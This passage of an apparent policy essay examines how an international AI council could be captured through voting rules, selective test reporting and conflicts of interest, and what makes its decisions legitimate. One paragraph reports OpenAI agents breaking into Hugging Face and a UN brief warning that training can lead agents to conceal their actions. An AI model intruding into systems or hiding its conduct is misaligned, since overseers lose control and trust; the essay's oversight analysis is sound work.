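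In 2006, Japan's side won a 33 to 32 vote on a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, 16 more than Japan's side had.

Blocking new restrictions was much easier. In 2018, 39 members voted for a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic and 25 voted against, though 17 votes against would have been enough to block it. At the same meeting, Japan lost a vote on resuming commercial whaling, and it left the IWC the following year.

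Whatever part aid played, supporters of whaling never had enough votes to loosen the main limit, but they had more than enough to block a new one. An AI council that required a three-quarters majority for every decision would probably leave developers in the same position. That would suit them well, because a fixed training cap becomes looser in effect each year without a vote.

### Controlling information and staff

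A developer may be able to effectively decide a council's vote without winning over any members, by shaping a report they all rely on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the expertise and computing power needed to evaluate advanced models are mostly in the places that build them, and that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

The shaping could be as simple as choosing which results to submit. If a safety test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time, a developer that has to submit the result of a single test has a 30% chance of getting its dangerous model through. Running the test five times and submitting only the best result raises that chance to 83%, assuming the results are independent. A council could prevent this by making developers register every test in advance and report all the results.

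Even experts who want to be independent may have little to go on besides information from AI companies. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a critical blog post, traces the UN panel's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two of Anthropic's own pages and a post by a participant in the company's security programme. The claims may well be correct, but these sources share an interest, so they don't independently confirm one another.

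Staff can have interests of their own. Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, writes that UN agencies compete for responsibilities and sometimes advise governments using self-serving readings of the rules. An AI council's inspectors might also hope for a much better-paid job at one of the companies they inspect.

Officials who control the agenda are more attractive targets for capture. Under MIRI's September 2025 draft, only the secretariat can propose a change to the training cap. A developer that wanted to prevent a cut could therefore concentrate on one director-general instead of eight governments. Letting any three members put a proposal to a vote would remove this advantage.

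### The UN panel's conflicts of interest

Four of the 40 members of the UN's panel are employees of large American technology companies. They are too few to outvote their colleagues, but a few members who know a subject well can strongly influence a text written by consensus. Oweke notes that some such companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

The employers also have stakes in other developers. Google had invested at least $2.5 billion in Anthropic by 2024, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table*. A rule that barred members from discussions of their own company's models would not cover these investments.

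On 25 September 2026, Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Other published records show similar ties through one co-chair's work and the panel's own funding.

Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair, founded and helps to lead LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*. In total, its donors gave nearly $30 million. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* also describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic.

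The panel depends on donations. The General Assembly told Secretary-General Guterres to support it "within existing resources", and when a journalist objected that the UN had none, he replied that he was sure money could be found, as a United Nations transcript shows. The panel's first report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought just under 50,000 shares in Anthropic, for which it had committed $1.5 million. If it kept them, they would now be worth far more than that.

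These links could influence the panel in different ways. An investor in Anthropic could lose money from strict limits. Many of LawZero's backers worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so any influence they had would more likely strengthen the panel's warnings than weaken them.

None of this shows that money changed a finding. Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel in July for not publishing the size of its donations or its members' interests, but they wrote that this was "not evidence of capture" and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. One of the critics had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published their article has also received Omidyar money. It is hard to find people who understand AI and have no connection to anyone who pays for it.

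The panel has also criticised a leading developer. Four days before Ahmed's article appeared, it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's immediate lesson as a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices, and adds that current training methods can lead agents to conceal what they do. A panel under OpenAI's control would be unlikely to have written this. The brief is weaker evidence that the panel is independent of donors who want governments to take the loss of control over AI more seriously, since those donors would have welcomed it.

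The UN's general answer to such concerns, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's FAQ, is that members have to disclose their interests. But the resolution sets no rule for what happens once a member has declared a conflict, so the panel's chairs have to write one.

### What the remedies cost in expertise

The simplest protection is to exclude anyone with ties to AI companies, as the EU does for its scientific panel. If the UN did the same, its panel would lose the people who know best how large companies build and test their systems. But keeping them could expose the panel's reports to allegations of bias. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of national science academies, warns that such allegations can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

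Requiring disclosure loses much less expertise, although a few candidates may refuse to reveal their finances. Tucker and colleagues describe three versions. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues recommend public declarations for the UN panel, which seems right for a body whose only power is to persuade. But although readers learn about a conflict, the member who has it can still write the affected paragraph.

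Recusal keeps members out of decisions in which they have a stake. Under a narrow rule, the Google DeepMind employee would step aside from a finding about Google's models, and 39 experts would remain. A broader rule that also covered investments, research grants and donors could exclude many of the people who understood the question. Those members could still answer their colleagues' questions, then leave before the drafting or the vote.

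On a council that votes, recusal also affects the threshold. Suppose three of 15 members step aside from a two-thirds decision. If the motion still needs ten votes, it must win ten of the remaining 12, so each recusal works like a vote against. A developer could then block a shutdown by giving several members a conflict of interest. If the rule counts only the members who may vote, the motion needs eight votes.

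Another option is to limit the number of members with conflicts of interest in any one group. An expert body could allow, say, at most two company employees in each working group. Each group could then draw on their knowledge without depending on it.

Random selection makes it hard to know in advance whom to influence. The WTO's Appellate Body used procedures meant to be random and unpredictable to choose which three of its seven members heard each case. An AI council could draw five assessors from a pool of 60 qualified experts whenever it had to judge a model. If 12 of the 60 favoured the developer, a random draw would give them a majority of the five only about 5% of the time, whereas a developer allowed to pick the five could have a majority every time.

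But a random draw does not account for expertise. If only six of the 60 assessors had tested the most advanced models, a draw of five would have a 58% chance of including none of them. The council could avoid this by drawing at least one assessor from each speciality. It should also hold the draw shortly before the assessment, so a developer has little time to approach the people chosen.

Staggered terms prevent one successful campaign from filling every seat. All 40 terms on the UN panel end on 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. A single round of appointments could therefore replace the whole panel. If a council of 15 filled five seats a year, someone who started without allies and won every open seat would need two years to control a simple majority and three to control three-quarters of the seats.

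A council with staggered terms loses almost no expertise, because experienced members are always there to help new ones. But staggered terms offer little protection against blocking. Under a three-quarters rule, four allied members can stop a decision, and a campaign could win those seats in its first year.

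## What makes a council's decisions legitimate

Even if no outside interest controlled a council, it could lack the right to shut down a company's AI system. Voters might trust it anyway, or they might ignore a council that did have that right.

### The right to decide and the belief in it

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) distinguish normative legitimacy, which is the right to decide, from sociological legitimacy, which is the belief that an institution has that right. On their account, a legitimate council is justified in issuing orders, and the people it addresses have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular order. Similarly, a club member who has agreed to follow the rules has a moral reason to follow even a silly one.

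Suppose a council pauses a model whose developer is sure it is safe. If the council has the right to decide, the developer has a reason to stop the model and argue its case afterwards; otherwise, it has little reason to obey except fear of being caught.

Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice. Governments disagree about how to share the benefits of AI fairly, so a council that had to be fully just before anyone supported it would never get started. Progress towards justice also depends on working institutions.

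Public trust matters because a council relies on governments to enforce its orders, and elected governments rely on voters. But a council could win that trust by hiding its mistakes, so trust alone doesn't give it the right to decide.

### Fair procedure and good results

A council might justify its decisions by how it makes them or by what they achieve. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls these input and output legitimacy. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998), he ties them to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people".

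Consensus gives decisions input legitimacy, because members can hardly complain about a decision they accepted, but it often does badly on output legitimacy, because one objector can block any solution. Majority rule makes decisions easier to reach, but the losers need a reason to accept them. Scharpf thinks that fair voting provides that reason only if the majority cares about the minority's welfare, which requires a sense of shared identity.

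The United States and China do not have the kind of bond with each other, or with most other countries, that leads people to accept a vote they lost. If a council voted eight to seven to stop an American model, it could not expect Americans to accept the order just because a majority had voted for it. The council would also have to convince them that the model was dangerous.

Scharpf (2003) explains in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that how much justification a decision needs also depends on how much people stand to lose from it. For decades, few people complained that the European Union was undemocratic, because its policies had broad support from governments and didn't seem to threaten anything voters cared about strongly. WAICO's work on training and technical standards may also draw few complaints at first. An order to shut down a system that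 hospitals use would need much stronger justification.

A council's output legitimacy depends on preventing abuse of its power as well as solving problems, and these goals can conflict. Each extra veto makes it harder for the council to harass a company, but also harder for it to stop a dangerous model.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) adds a category, throughput, for what happens between input and output. It covers whether officials work efficiently and openly, consult people and answer for what they do. Two councils with identical seats and voting rules could differ greatly in throughput.

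An institution that relies on good results can lose support quickly when they get worse. The share of Europeans who trusted the EU fell from 57% in September 2007 to 33% at the end of 2012, during the financial and euro crises, according to *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014). An AI council would also have trouble demonstrating good results, because people could see the losses from a pause but not the disaster it had prevented. Even a very successful council might therefore depend on people's trust in its procedures.

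### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler tests of an institution's right to decide. The consent of states is not enough, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but a poor democracy can't easily refuse to join a body like the WTO, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests. Global democracy is out of reach for now because no worldwide political community exists to support it.

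Their own standard combines several requirements:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution should not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- It should provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- It should follow its own procedures and pursue the goals it claims to have.
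- It should give outsiders the information to judge it and to challenge its goals, and there should be independent groups able to use that information.

An institution doesn't have to meet every requirement perfectly to be legitimate. Its claim to legitimacy gets stronger as it meets more of them more fully, and people can reasonably expect less of it if the alternatives are terrible.

MIRI's two-member council would do poorly on the last requirement, since its inspectors would not have to explain a refusal. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their most controversial decisions publicly and give critics time to respond. They also warn that accountability can be of the wrong sort, as at the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable to its largest donors. A council that answered only to the United States and China would have the same problem.

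An AI council would have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as a developer's designs or instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. But outsiders have reason to distrust an institution they can't check. The council could let independent reviewers read the confidential evidence and report publicly whether it supported the council's order.

Under this standard, the consent of an undemocratic government adds nothing to the council's right to decide. China's membership would therefore strengthen the council's legitimacy only by improving its results, since a council without China could not control much of the world's most advanced AI.

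American consent would count for more, but the United States would not have to agree to every order. Buchanan and Keohane point out that an institution for preventing unjust wars would not lose legitimacy because a democracy waging one opposed it. Similarly, an order to stop a dangerous American model would not be illegitimate just because the United States opposed it. If the United States refused to accept the council at all, that would be a much more serious objection.

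### The argument for a broad council

At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua reported. The usual argument for giving every region a seat has three premises:

1. The council's decisions bind everyone.
2. People have a right to a say in decisions that bind them.
3. A seat for their region gives them that say.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a training cap directly restricts only the few organisations able to train very large models, so a council's decisions do not literally bind everyone. But the cap affects nearly everyone, because it changes what AI can do for them and how likely AI is to harm them.

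*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) distinguishes between being subject to an authority and being affected by its decisions. Its example is a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which improves the weather in some countries and worsens it in others. Governments that have no vote on the project send spies and soldiers instead. A company that trained a dangerous AI system would put foreigners in much the same position. An argument about who should have a say is therefore stronger if it starts from the people whom decisions affect rather than the people subject to an authority.

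The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that giving affected people a right to participate was probably the best general principle of inclusion available. He also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. Fung and Gray recount that a Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

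### Whether everyone affected should have a vote

Stilz argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that being affected by a decision is often not enough to entitle someone to a say in it. In an example she takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but none should get a vote. Similarly, Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016 but didn't owe them a say in its admissions policy. People and institutions have a right to make some choices for themselves, within limits set by justice.

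This is a good objection to a council with very broad powers. Whether a country uses AI tutors in its schools is its own business, even if a foreign company loses sales. But Stilz also thinks decision-makers must not impose significant harm on outsiders, so the objection doesn't give any country the right to train a model that could kill people elsewhere. The case for including everyone is strongest when a council regulates only the most dangerous systems.

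Stilz also distinguishes between having a vote and having one's interests considered. Suppose factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia, and both populations vote on a limit. The 30 million Peruvians could outvote the 10 million Bolivians and keep polluting. An international commission might protect the Bolivians better if it heard their case and let them appeal, even though neither country had a vote.

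Small countries could face the same problem on an AI council with votes based on population. Large countries that made money from AI could outvote them and leave them exposed to its risks. A right to receive reasons and appeal might be worth more to a small country than a tiny share of the votes. But countries without a vote would have to trust whoever appointed the people hearing the appeals. Some philosophers think people should have a vote as a mark of equal status, whether or not it improves decisions. Stilz mentions this view but sets it aside.

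Even if affected people should have a vote, it is unclear how much each vote should count. Some of the scholars whom Fung and Gray discuss would give people influence in proportion to how strongly a decision affects them. This principle supports extra votes for the United States and China, which would bear most of the commercial cost of a training cap. It also supports distributing votes by population, because a worldwide disaster would threaten everyone. Every vote on the cap would involve both the commercial cost and the risk of disaster, so the principle doesn't settle how to weight the votes.

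### Whether a regional seat gives people a say

The claim about regional seats is the weakest of the three. A person's views would have to influence their government, which would have to influence the region's representative, who would then cast one vote among many.

That chain breaks at the start if the government ignores its people. If a dictator wins a regional seat, the country's citizens still have no say. Requiring every state's consent would be even worse, because it would give what Buchanan and Keohane call a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Excluding such governments wouldn't give their citizens a voice either, and it would keep out China. A council may have to include them because it needs their cooperation, but it shouldn't claim that they represent the people they rule.

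A democratic government doesn't answer to voters in neighbouring countries. If African states had three elected seats on MIRI's 15-member council and took turns, each would serve two years out of every 36. Neighbouring states may also want different things. Robert Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle Adieu* that physical closeness used to be a good guide to who should vote together, because it went along with other things that matter morally, but no longer is.

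It is also hard to argue that people have an equal say when states of very different sizes have equal votes. If all 193 UN members voted, the 97 with the smallest populations could form a majority with roughly 4% of the world's people. Regional seats can have a similar effect. If the ten elected seats in MIRI's proposal were split equally among regions, Eastern Europe would have one seat for every 95 million people and Asia-Pacific one for every 1.65 billion, not counting the populations of permanent members.

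Equal votes protect small states from large ones, which is a reasonable aim. A council could protect both states and people by requiring a majority of members that also represents a majority of the population, as in the Council of the EU's double test.

When a shutdown is urgent, there may be no time to consult most of the people it affects. If six members or a technical secretariat ordered a pause overnight, the order could still be legitimate even though nearly everyone had no say in it. Democracies let central banks and regulators make binding decisions without a vote. Scharpf explains that this independence generally rests on laws that define the officials' goals and powers, and that elected politicians can change those laws.

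The parties to an AI treaty could similarly approve an emergency power in advance, limit it to pauses and have the full council review each one. However, a national parliament can usually take back a regulator's powers with an ordinary law, whereas a single party could block an amendment to MIRI's September draft. The emergency power itself should therefore expire unless the parties renew it. These safeguards wouldn't justify using the power to decommission a model, because a later review can't restore a model whose parameters have been deleted.

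With these corrections, the argument supports giving everyone some influence over the council's rules and a way to challenge its decisions. Giving seats to a broad range of regions and states is one way to do this, but the argument doesn't show that any particular region or state must have one.

### The case for a narrow council that can act

The main argument for starting with a few powerful states is that a broad council would be of little use if they ignored it.

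The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, puts political feasibility first among his requirements. He admits that his group of nine founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to prevent one country from making all the decisions. He thinks the project would be more legitimate than an American government project but less so than one led by the UN. He prefers it to a UN project partly because it is more feasible and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries.

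Countries outside the project would get benefits instead of votes. Half of the equity reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and the rest by population. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. In Scharpf's terms, this would be government for these countries but not by them. But they could do little if the members broke their promises, especially once the project had built AI far more powerful than anyone else's.

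Buchanan and Keohane offer some support for a narrow council. They think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states dominating an institution than from what those states do outside one. A council of two or nine countries that prevented a catastrophe would also help the rest of the world far more than a larger council that failed to prevent it.

But under their standard, legitimacy also depends on whether a feasible alternative would be much better, and powerful states help determine what is feasible. The United States could make a broad council impossible by refusing to join, then defend a narrow one as the only option. Its refusal might give other countries a good reason to accept the narrow council as the best available, but it wouldn't give the United States a right to run the council.

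MacAskill's argument is therefore most convincing for a temporary arrangement designed to admit more countries. It would also help if the founders publicly explained why they rejected broader designs, so others could judge whether those designs were impossible.

### The vote on the UN's panel

A UN body on AI has already won broad support despite opposition from a leading AI power. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The 117 supporters made up about 61% of the UN's 193 members, and 72 members had no recorded vote.

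The American representative called the panel and the accompanying dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She disputed the UN's right to act at all, even though the panel only publishes assessments.

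Ukraine's objection was much narrower. Its representative supported the panel and had "serious reservations" only about the Russian nominee's possible conflict of interest. The United Kingdom urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

The American objection didn't stop the panel, because the panel can review research without US permission. Shutting down an American model would take the US government's help, and the vote suggests that overwhelming support from other countries would not secure that help.

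The United States might also reject a narrow council, because its concerns about sovereignty and strategic competition would apply at least as strongly to a council on which China could veto American proposals. The vote reflects one administration's policy, which a later one could change. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American to a UN oversight body without a vote, so the United States was not rejecting international bodies in general.

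### What delegates and the public think

Surveys can show which features make people more likely to believe that a council has the right to decide, but they can't establish whether it does. In *Who performs better?*, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) used a survey to compare 49 international organisations on how well they solved problems and how legitimate their output seemed. According to Forethought, the respondents worked at international organisations.

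In the study, regional organisations got higher legitimacy ratings than global ones, and organisations open to non-state actors got higher ratings than those that were not. Organisations with independent secretariats got better ratings for solving problems. Deliberative diplomacy, in which delegates discuss the merits of a proposal instead of only bargaining over it, stood out among the factors because it was associated with higher ratings for both legitimacy and problem-solving.

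This suggests that a council could act more effectively by strengthening its secretariat, and appear more legitimate by opening its meetings to outsiders. But the study found associations, which don't prove that either change would work. People inside these organisations may also judge them differently than the public does.

An experiment on the public gives better evidence of cause and effect. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States between September and November 2016. They randomly divided the respondents into seven groups of roughly 820. Six groups read a short positive statement about an organisation, such as that it held its meetings in public, and the seventh read nothing. All respondents then rated their confidence in the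 organisation from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated the experiment for the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

The table shows how much each type of statement raised average confidence across the three subjects.

| What the statement was about | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Benefits for democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.43 |
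| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decision-making | 0.26 |

All six increases were statistically significant, so both fair procedure and good results seem to matter. An equal say had the smallest effect, which slightly weakens the argument for broad seating. But Dellmuth and colleagues compared each statement with no statement, not with the other five, so the ranking could partly reflect chance or wording. In a later study of seven organisations in the same four countries, Dellmuth and Tallberg again found that information about both procedure and performance changed people's views.

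Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, but only the two about democracy and transparency raised confidence in the UN's work on security, and none had a significant effect for climate change. One possible reason for the difference is that people demand more of organisations with more power over them, and the IMF has far-reaching authority while the UN's climate body has very little. If so, an AI council that could order shutdowns would have to satisfy the public on nearly every count. But people also know less about the IMF than about the UN, so new information about it may have changed more minds.

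The effects were small, at most about half a point on the scale. Dellmuth and colleagues think they would be larger in real life, where people hear about an organisation repeatedly and react more strongly to bad news than to good. But survey respondents read a single favourable sentence with no one disputing it, whereas a real council's critics would respond. The experiment also did not ask people to choose between features. Someone who likes both equal votes and quick decisions might give up either one when a dangerous system is running.
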